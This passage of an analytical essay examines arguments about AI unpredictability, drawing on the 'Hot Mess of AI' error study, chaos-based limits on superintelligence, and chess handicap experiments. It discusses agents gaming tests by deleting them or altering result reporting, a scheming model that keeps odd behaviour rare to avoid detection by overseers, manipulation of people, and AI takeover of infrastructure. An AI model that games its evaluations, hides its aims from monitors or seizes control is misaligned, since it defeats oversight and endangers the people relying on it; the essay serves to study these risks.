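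In a reply, Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model but defended the rest. He would rather have the highly incoherent model, because any wrong goal it pursued would be less likely to stay the same between copies or over time. He thinks a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. He also expects measured trends in the two kinds of error to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

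Some readers found the idea implausible, since AI companies are trying to build systems that can stay on course through long projects. Sohl-Dickstein answered that they were confusing the total amount of error with the share due to variance. Companies work hard to reduce the total, but not to change that share. He is right that the two can change independently. A model may complete longer and longer tasks while its remaining failures become more scattered.

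The current version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the term "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence", though the conference listing still has the older word. Anthropic's blog post on the study now uses "error incoherence" too. In the discussion, a co-author conceded that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The same co-author agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment.

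### Whether scattered errors lack a purpose

The measure was designed to separate a wrong goal from no goal, but the table of imaginary models shows why it can't do this on its own. A student who wants to fail an exam may pick a different wrong option each time. The student fails predictably and on purpose, yet a third of the error counts as variance because the measure records which option the student chose, when the student's goal was only to answer wrongly.

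The last row matters more for Sohl-Dickstein's reply about schemers. A model that gives the right answer in 99% of runs and the same wrong answer in the other 1% has an error-incoherence of 99%. The figure is the same whether the wrong answer is a slip caused by an unlucky token or a deliberate but rare choice. A schemer therefore counts as bias only if it acts on its aim in most of the sampled runs. With 30 runs per question, an action that occurs 1% of the time has a 74% chance of never appearing.

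Consistent errors can occur without purpose. A model that has learned a false date will repeat it on every run, and a mistake in the answer key can make correct answers look like bias. RobertM objects that bias due to a lack of ability differs from bias due to what a system tends to do. Sohl-Dickstein found this distinction unclear, but a student could repeatedly give wrong answers in an exam either because they don't know the subject or because they are trying to fail. Changing the incentive would help tell these cases apart, since only the student who was trying to fail could start answering correctly.

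*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single figure for variance combines failures with different causes and remedies. A model's answers can vary because of sampling temperature, rounding errors or a change in the examples at the start of its prompt. Lowering the temperature might remove much of the variation from sampling but leave the effect of the examples untouched.

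Error-incoherence is still useful for prediction. A company that sees a model make the same mistake on every run can predict that mistake and add a check to catch it. If the mistakes differ each time, the company can predict only how often they will occur, but may be able to remove many of them by comparing several attempts.

To find out whether the failures serve a goal, researchers would also have to block one method and see whether the system finds another. Suppose a programming agent raises its score by deleting tests that its code fails. If researchers protect the tests and the agent then alters the program that reports the results, it is acting differently but still raising its score. GPT-5.6 Sol's methods of cheating in METR's tests would also look varied in a list of errors, but all of them could help raise its score.

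## What goes wrong in arguments about AI risk when the kinds are confused

Several common arguments about advanced AI start from a true statement about one kind of unpredictability and reach a conclusion that only another kind would support. Some people use them to argue that AI is too dangerous to build, others to argue that it poses little danger. In most of them, the mistake is in a single step, and writing out the premises makes it visible.

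### Knowing nothing about a superintelligence

A superintelligence would plan better than any person, so people couldn't consistently predict its exact actions. Some writers conclude that people can't know anything about the world after such a machine arrives. This doesn't follow, because being unable to predict the machine's actions doesn't imply being unable to predict their outcomes. Vinge came close to the same conclusion when he wrote of extrapolations that ended in the unknowable.

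*Unpredictability of AI* collects several replies to Vinge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to colonise space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also suggested that its creators' values would determine what the world became, so a forecaster could list the plausible values and work out which kind of world would best satisfy each. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, argued that people can at least rule out anything physically impossible.

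Nielsen's forecasts are the safest because they don't depend on the machine's goal. The nearest star after the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so no probe will get there in three years, whoever designs it, unless current physics is badly wrong. Bostrom's forecast about space would hold for many goals but not all. His forecast based on the creators' values also assumes that the creators succeed in giving the machine those values.

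*Pessimism about AI Safety*, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's entry in an essay contest on AI, describes a hypothetical robot that engineers train to find a red square in a maze. The robot may learn to value the colour red instead, and start painting the ground once it has access to paint. A forecaster who knew only what the engineers wanted would predict the wrong result.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place the behaviour of smarter systems behind an "epistemic event horizon" and decline to give a probability of catastrophe, but they still say their argument is a reason to think catastrophe more likely. Complete ignorance about outcomes couldn't support that claim, since it would give no more reason to expect a bad outcome than a good one. The claim makes better sense as a criticism of safety research. If the research works less well than people hoped, anyone who was counting on it should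 become more worried.

### Whether safety requires predicting actions

Yampolskiy's paper reaches a stronger practical conclusion, that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". Written out in full, the argument seems to be:

1. Nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its final goals.
2. Nobody can be certain that a system is safe without predicting its specific actions.
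3. Therefore, nobody can be certain that a superintelligence is safe.

Yampolskiy offers a proof of the first premise but doesn't state the second, which moves from uncertainty about steps to uncertainty about outcomes. His conclusion counts against the second premise, because he grants that people can typically predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. The chess tablebase program is a counterexample, because nobody watching can foresee its moves, yet a proof that covers all of them shows that it will win.

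The second premise looks more plausible when safety depends on how a system reaches its goal. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many ways to reach a desirable result, most of them unsafe. A visitor who knows only that the car will reach the airport doesn't know whether the driver will hit a pedestrian on the way. To rule this out, the visitor needs good reason to think that the driver cares about pedestrians and drives well, but doesn't need to know the turns. The outcome to predict then includes both reaching the airport and nobody getting hurt.

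This forecast requires much fuller knowledge of the planner's goal than a forecast of a chess result does. A chess program aims only to win, whereas a system that runs a power grid could do many kinds of damage while still supplying electricity. Its developers would have to make it avoid all of them.

If a developer can predict a system's outcomes without predicting its actions, they can try to argue that no action the system takes will cause serious harm. This is the same general form of argument used earlier for chess moves. The evidence would have to come from the system's design, its goals and its record. That evidence might fall well short of certainty, but so does the evidence that aircraft and bridges are safe. Yampolskiy agrees that people can still work towards "Safer AI".

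### A version about outcomes

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum avoid the mistake in the second premise. They accept that safety doesn't require predicting every output, since a system with fully predictable outputs would be pointless. They care whether the results fall within a target set, such as all the futures in which humanity survives. They suspect nobody can predict even this for a system smarter than its makers.

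Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) used the halting problem to show that no method can judge the safety of every AI. Computer scientists have proved that no method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. An AI could run an arbitrary program and start hurting people if that program stops. Judging whether such an AI is safe would require knowing whether its program stops, so a method that worked for every AI would have to solve the halting problem.

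As Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, the same reasoning shows that no method can decide for every program whether it behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators. The proof rules out a test that works on every possible system, but a test for a particular system may still exist, especially if engineers designed that system to be easy to check. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think that developers have to show that their systems belong to a class that people can check.

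Their own argument concerns deliberation, the process of weighing reasons before deciding:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a method could predict with certainty that a sufficiently intelligent system was safe, the system could use the method to predict the results of its own deliberation about harmful actions.
3. Therefore, no such method exists.

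They support the second premise by assuming that the method would be simpler than the system, and that a sufficiently intelligent system can use anything much simpler than itself.

A safety forecast doesn't have to predict exactly what a system will decide. A chess program that can play only legal moves can predict, before it starts searching, that it will choose a legal one, though it has to search to find out which. The forecast is easy because the program never considers illegal moves. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that a general AI will at some point consider harmful actions, and that its choice will then depend on the reasons it finds. That may be true of many systems, but it is an assumption about their design and goals, and doesn't follow from their intelligence.

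They also concede that the argument doesn't apply to probabilities. People can be fairly sure that they won't have ice cream for dinner without thinking about it carefully. The argument therefore leaves room for strong but uncertain evidence of safety. They reply that the stakes are too high for informal estimates, and they have a point. A 99% forecast is good enough for a bet on Kasparov, but if 20 developers each release a system with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 18%.

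They add a second objection to probabilistic forecasts, based on the "good regulator" theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970). They take the theorem to mean that a controller must share the structure of whatever it controls, so a system that could keep a powerful AI in check would be as complex and dangerous as the AI. But a thermostat can hold a room at 20°C without modelling the air currents. How much a controller must model depends on the result it has to secure and on what disturbs it. This answer is less reassuring when the disturbance comes from a better planner working against the controller.

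Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's strongest point is about the hope of predicting a system's results from its utility function, a formula for how much it values each outcome. If the formula only summarises what the system tends to do, as "rabbits want carrots" summarises what rabbits eat, the forecaster has to predict the behaviour first. If the system acquires its goal in training, its makers may misidentify the goal, as with the robot in the maze. They grant that building a known goal directly into the system would solve the prediction problem, but they regard this as a fantasy for the kinds of system developers actually train.

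That concession matters because it implies that the main obstacle is not knowing the goal, whereas they attribute the problem to a general trade-off between intelligence and predictability. When we know a system's goal, greater intelligence makes its steps harder to predict but the outcome easier to predict. Even a less intelligent system can be dangerous if we don't know its goal. Their practical worry is still valid, but it is a reason to research what goals systems acquire.

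### Expecting to foresee what code will do

People who doubt that AI is dangerous sometimes say that a computer only follows its program. They argue that the program is deterministic, or would be if its makers switched off the randomness, so anyone with the code and the inputs could work out every output. They conclude that the makers, who have the code, can foresee what it will do. People sometimes make the same argument about a future AI whose workings researchers have made transparent.

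The mistake here is to assume that the makers can foresee whatever they could work out in principle. They don't know everything that follows from what they know, so removing randomness and opacity still leaves the Vingean uncertainty, as it does with the tablebase. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that even Stockfish doesn't work out everything that follows from the rules of chess.

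Running a copy of the system doesn't fully predict what the original will do, because the copy needs the same inputs. A system that deals with people and markets will receive inputs that nobody has yet, and its own actions will change some of them. Testing the system in an isolated environment is safer, but that environment may differ from the real world in ways that affect the system's choices, particularly if the system can detect that it is being tested.

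Transparency can still help a lot in predicting outcomes. If researchers could look inside the maze robot and see that it valued red surfaces, they could predict trouble with the paint without knowing which part of the floor it would paint first.

### Chaos as a limit on intelligence

The next argument aims to show that superintelligence would be less powerful than people fear. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give its fullest version. They define a superintelligence generously, as something with unlimited memory and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew every force and position at one instant. Heninger and Johnson answer that nobody can measure these things perfectly, and that chaos turns the smallest error into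 a large one. In its broadest form, the argument is:

1. Skill at most tasks depends on predicting what will follow from each choice.
2. Many important systems are chaotic, and no intelligence can predict their details beyond the prediction horizon.
3. Therefore, greater intelligence brings little advantage in dealing with those systems.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* starts from a similar premise, that the main function of cognition is to predict the future and plan accordingly.

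*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (Heninger and Johnson, AI Impacts, 2023) compares three games. Most people can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence can't do much better. In chess, computers have become much better than the best humans. In pinball, no player, however intelligent, can plan beyond a few uncontrolled bounces. Weather prediction has a similar limit. Forecasts for the next few days have improved steadily, but after about ten days a detailed simulation is less accurate than the historical averages for the same place.

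Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might predict the statistics of a chaotic system better than people do. But in some systems the statistics change unpredictably over time, and in others they depend on exactly how the system started.

Heninger and Johnson's clearest target is a story they have heard about an AI confined to a computer. The AI says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with tiny factories capable of killing everyone. Heninger and Johnson call the story ridiculous because at some point the chain would pass through a chaotic system, and the AI could no longer predict what came next. They admit that they found no written example and that few people's fears depend on the story.

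Barak and Edelman apply the idea to strategy in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They expect AI to surpass people in fields such as engineering, where others can judge each piece of work. They expect a smaller advantage in running companies and countries, where plans take years and depend on many unpredictable people. They think the real contest would be between an AI with long-term plans and humans using powerful AI tools that have only short-term goals.

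As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite cognitive test scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Doctors averaged 7.4, economists 7.0, and lawyers and political scientists 6.8, compared with 6.4 for members of parliament and 6.2 for mayors. But in the same data, chief executives' scores rise with company size, from 5.8 in the smallest firms to 6.7 in the largest. If larger organisations are more chaotic, this trend counts against their argument. Voters and company boards also choose leaders for qualities other than intelligence.

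Heninger and Johnson suggest charm as one such quality. They think chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence but doesn't remove it, because good rules of thumb for a chaotic world are hard to find. They therefore doubt Barak and Edelman's conclusion that humans with AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

### Brains and manipulation

Heninger and Johnson make their boldest claims about the human brain. They report that single neurons, small networks of neurons and networks in the sense organs can behave chaotically in some conditions and regularly in others. When neurons are chaotic, the Lyapunov time (the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7) is typically less than a second. They conclude that even the most accurate copy of a brain would stop matching the original within a second.

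That conclusion is a little too strong, because the horizon also depends on the accuracy of the copy. If the Lyapunov time were one second and the copy's starting error one part in a billion, the error would take about 21 seconds to reach full size. Still, the limit would be seconds or minutes, far too short for a detailed forecast of someone's week.

If this is right, a superintelligence couldn't manipulate a person by testing thousands of sentences on an exact simulation of them and picking the one with the best result. Heninger and Johnson also think it would be harder to design an image or text that reliably triggered a precise response. They accept that much human behaviour is predictable, because the relevant parts of the brain may be non-chaotic or have stable statistics, and because people can use their own similar brains to guess what others will do. They hadn't checked how well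 people can already brainwash one another, which they call an obvious test.

They add that chaos would make it harder to build a general AI by emulating a brain. They list estimates of the computing power required, which range from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations per second. When they wrote, nobody had made a simulation that behaved like the worm *C. elegans*, although it has only 302 neurons and scientists had known the connections between them since 1986. This problem affects one route to advanced AI, but developers built today's language models without emulating a brain.

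### Steering without long forecasts

Critics reply that planners often don't need long forecasts, because they can observe what happens and correct it. Suppose a player wants a ball to stay within 2 cm of a chosen path between Heninger's disks for 100 bounces, and errors grow fivefold at each bounce. If the player can only launch the ball, the starting error must be below about 10⁻⁷¹ metres, which is physically impossible. If the player can also nudge the ball between bounces, each nudge only has to bring it back to within 4 mm of the path.

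The rules of pinball forbid such nudges, but engineers can often make them in the systems they control. Fast controllers in fusion experiments adjust magnetic fields to hold a very unstable plasma in place. A crude method can also work if it is fast enough. A rigid pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot vibrates up and down quickly, although nothing in the device predicts how the pendulum would fall.

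A planner can also keep chaotic details from affecting its goal. A farmer can't forecast next summer's rain but can install irrigation and buy insurance. Heninger and Johnson observe that any intelligent designer has a reason to reduce chaos, because plans work better in predictable surroundings. They also concede that people can sometimes engineer chaos away or control which pattern a chaotic system follows.

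Another problem with the broad argument is that it would rule out human success too. People live in the same chaotic world, with worse instruments than a superintelligence would have, yet they eradicated smallpox and landed on the Moon. To answer this objection, the argument must also assume that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. Chaos theory doesn't support that assumption, and scientists are still finding new regularities. Heninger and Johnson don't assert it, and they say that many tasks leave ample room to exceed human ability.

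The broad argument goes wrong in its last step. The prediction horizon limits forecasts of a process that nobody corrects, but the conclusion is about what a planner can achieve when it can intervene. A swindler, for example, watches how the victim reacts and adjusts the story, which doesn't require simulating the victim's brain. A fraudster whose message fools one recipient in a thousand can expect about 1,000 victims from a million messages, without being able to name any of them in advance.

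Several of Heninger and Johnson's conclusions still hold despite these replies. No planner can carry out a scheme that depends on a long, exact chain of chaotic events without intervening along the way, and none could predict a particular person's every thought for a week. Greater intelligence also helps less when a planner must act once and then wait. This is a practical reason to limit an AI's sensors and its means of acting, since a planner that can't observe or act on a chaotic system can't keep steering it.

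### Erratic failures and hidden cunning

A system can have a stable goal and still make varied errors. Today's AI systems often fail in inconsistent ways, and some people treat this as evidence that the systems have no stable goal. They infer that more capable systems won't pursue harmful aims consistently. Hägele and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more scattered as the models reasoned for longer, which gives this inference some support, although they make a more cautious claim about which failures are likely.

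If an AI agent makes an error on 5% of steps, and any uncorrected error ruins a 50-step project, it will complete about 8% of such projects. If it learns to catch and repair nine errors in ten, it will complete about 78%. The arithmetic is the same whether the project is to build a website or steal money. Erratic errors would therefore protect people from long harmful projects only as long as they also prevented the agent from finishing long useful ones. Whether a capable agent would attempt harmful projects depends on its goals, which we can't infer from its error rate.

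Strange failures also don't rule out superhuman ability. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* discusses fortresses, positions in which a player with fewer pieces can't be dislodged. Stockfish may evaluate such a position as winning because it has extra pieces, even when a beginner can see that they achieve nothing. According to another version of the essay, *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, the neural-network program Leela Chess Zero does no better on these positions. Both programs still beat every human. These examples don't show what a more general system would aim at.

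The reverse mistake is to conclude that a system must have a hidden plan because it did something strange. A better planner's actions often look strange, but faults and random sampling also produce strange actions, usually far more often. Kasparov reportedly reasoned this way about Deep Blue's rook move.

A system with a secret plan might try to avoid looking strange. Suppose, with invented figures, that an overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is scheming. A schemer does something odd in 1% of sessions because it is careful, while an ordinary faulty model does so in 5%. The overseer should lower the probability of scheming to 0.2% after one odd session, and raise it only to 1.04% after a normal one. If the overseer instead treats both odd and normal behaviour as strong signs of scheming, no observation can count against the theory. Blocking a route to the suspected goal would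 be a better test.

### Losing to a better planner

The argument that advanced AI is dangerous also relies on Vingean uncertainty, so it deserves the same scrutiny. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares extend the forecast that Stockfish will beat an amateur to cover AIs that act in the real world. They argue that the smarter these AIs are, the easier it is to predict that they will reach whatever outcome they are steering towards. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a chapter called "We'd Lose", according to the book's *Resources for Chapter 6*.

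Someone who says "we would lose, though we can't say how" isn't necessarily dodging the question. An amateur can say the same about a game with Stockfish and be right. But the forecast needs three things:

1. The AI's goals conflict with those of humanity, and the forecaster has good reason to think so.
2. The AI's advantage in planning is large enough to overcome whatever advantages people have.
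3. Skill decides the result, with little room for luck or for limits that apply equally to both sides.

In a game against Stockfish, all three are nearly certain. If a forecaster were 90% sure of each for an AI, and treated them as independent, the chance that all three held would be 73%. At 60% each, it would be 22%.

In chess, the players' goals conflict because the rules make one player's win the other's loss. Nothing comparable makes the goals of people and an AI conflict. The supplement's principle applies to "whatever destination" the AI has, so it would predict an excellent result from an AI that wanted what people want. Those who expect a conflict have to argue for it separately, for example from the difficulty of controlling what a system learns in training, or from Omohundro's point that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to seek resources. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the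 basic AI x-risk case* states as a separate step that AI systems with bad goals would be able to take control, either quickly through superior technology and strategy or gradually by accumulating power.

### How large an advantage is enough

Being the better planner isn't always enough to win. TechSpot reports that modern Stockfish is rated about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player in history. At that gap, Carlsen could expect to score about one point in every 100 games. But these figures assume both sides start with the same pieces.

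The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tested what happens when they don't. The AI safety communicator Robert Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details don't matter because "you just cannot expect to win". titotal, with an estimated rating of 1100, had about a one in 1.3 million chance against a full-strength Stockfish 14, so the experiment removed some of Stockfish's pieces:

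| What Stockfish played without | titotal's approximate win rate |
|---|---|
| A queen | 90% |
| Two bishops | 50% |
| A rook | 2% |
| A knight | 0%, in a few games |

With an extra queen, titotal beat Stockfish by avoiding large blunders and simplifying the game through exchanging pieces whenever possible. Miles's reasoning implies that titotal should have lost this game too, since Stockfish was still by far the better planner. Predicting the winner therefore requires comparing the players' resources as well as their skill.

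Removing Stockfish's rook helped titotal far less than removing its two bishops, although a rook is usually counted as worth only one pawn less. A rook normally stays in its corner until late in the game, so Stockfish could attack early, when the missing rook hardly mattered. An advantage helps little if its owner can't use it in time. Similarly, the world's combined armed forces would be of little use against a rogue AI that nobody had noticed.

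Weaker players also benefit less from extra material, because a player has to understand the game well enough to turn extra pieces into a win. As a child, titotal often lost to their father even when he played without a queen. So it also matters how well people understand a contest with a much smarter AI.

titotal acknowledges that the experiment can't show what would correspond to an extra queen in such a contest. Soldiers and weapons might count for less than chess pieces do, because armies have often won while badly outnumbered. On the other hand, if people discovered a rogue AI early, they could outnumber it enormously, and it would still depend on them for electricity and computers.

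### From the chessboard to the world

The strongest reason to apply the chess forecast to the real world is that a clever planner has more options there than in chess. Stockfish can't hide its pieces, invent new ones or turn its opponent's pieces against them. titotal grants that secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent party. A reader replied that an AI capable of deception wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak, so whether people discover it early enough to have an advantage also depends on who is more intelligent. Arbital points out that people of the 10th century couldn't have contained those of the 20th, although both had the same kind of brain. Yampolskiy also quotes this comparison.

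Barak and Edelman, however, expect people to use AI tools of their own against a rogue AI, for example to build computer systems with mathematical proofs of security. titotal suggests that people allied with a weaker but controllable AI might defeat a stronger one. Much would depend on whether those tools were reliable. If they shared the rogue system's goals, people would have mistaken some of their opponent's resources for their own.

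Luck may also matter more in the world than in chess. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an online discussion of the experiment, one participant argued that real life is so complex that even a small advantage in intelligence is probably decisive. Another answered that the world is too uncertain for this, so intelligence helps only on average over a very long time and might not decide a single struggle for world domination.

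How reliably the smarter side wins depends on the number of rounds in the contest and the size of its advantage. Suppose it wins each independent round 55% of the time. Its chance of winning the majority of rounds is 55% in a contest of one round, 84% in 101 rounds, and 99.9% in 1,001 rounds. A slow competition for money and influence would give a small advantage many chances to add up. A sudden crisis might be decided by one accident, such as an engineer happening to read the right log file. A very large advantage could decide even a single round, as it does in chess.

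The comparison between Stockfish and a superintelligence is weakest in its evidence. An amateur's confidence that Stockfish will win is based on thousands of recorded games against strong opponents, played under the same rules as the next game. No such record exists for contests between humanity and a superintelligence. A forecaster who assumes that the AI's advantage is large enough to win has treated capability uncertainty as Vingean uncertainty. A critic who concludes that people would probably win because nobody can describe the AI's winning plan makes a different mistake, since people should expect to be unable to describe a better planner's plan.

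Detailed scenarios can still help, even though nobody should expect a superintelligence to follow them. If security experts can describe several ways for an AI to take over a power grid using abilities people already understand, an AI that plans better than they do will probably have at least those options. If every scenario fails because the AI needs human help at some stage, control over that help might offset the AI's better planning, as an extra queen can let a weaker chess player beat a stronger one.
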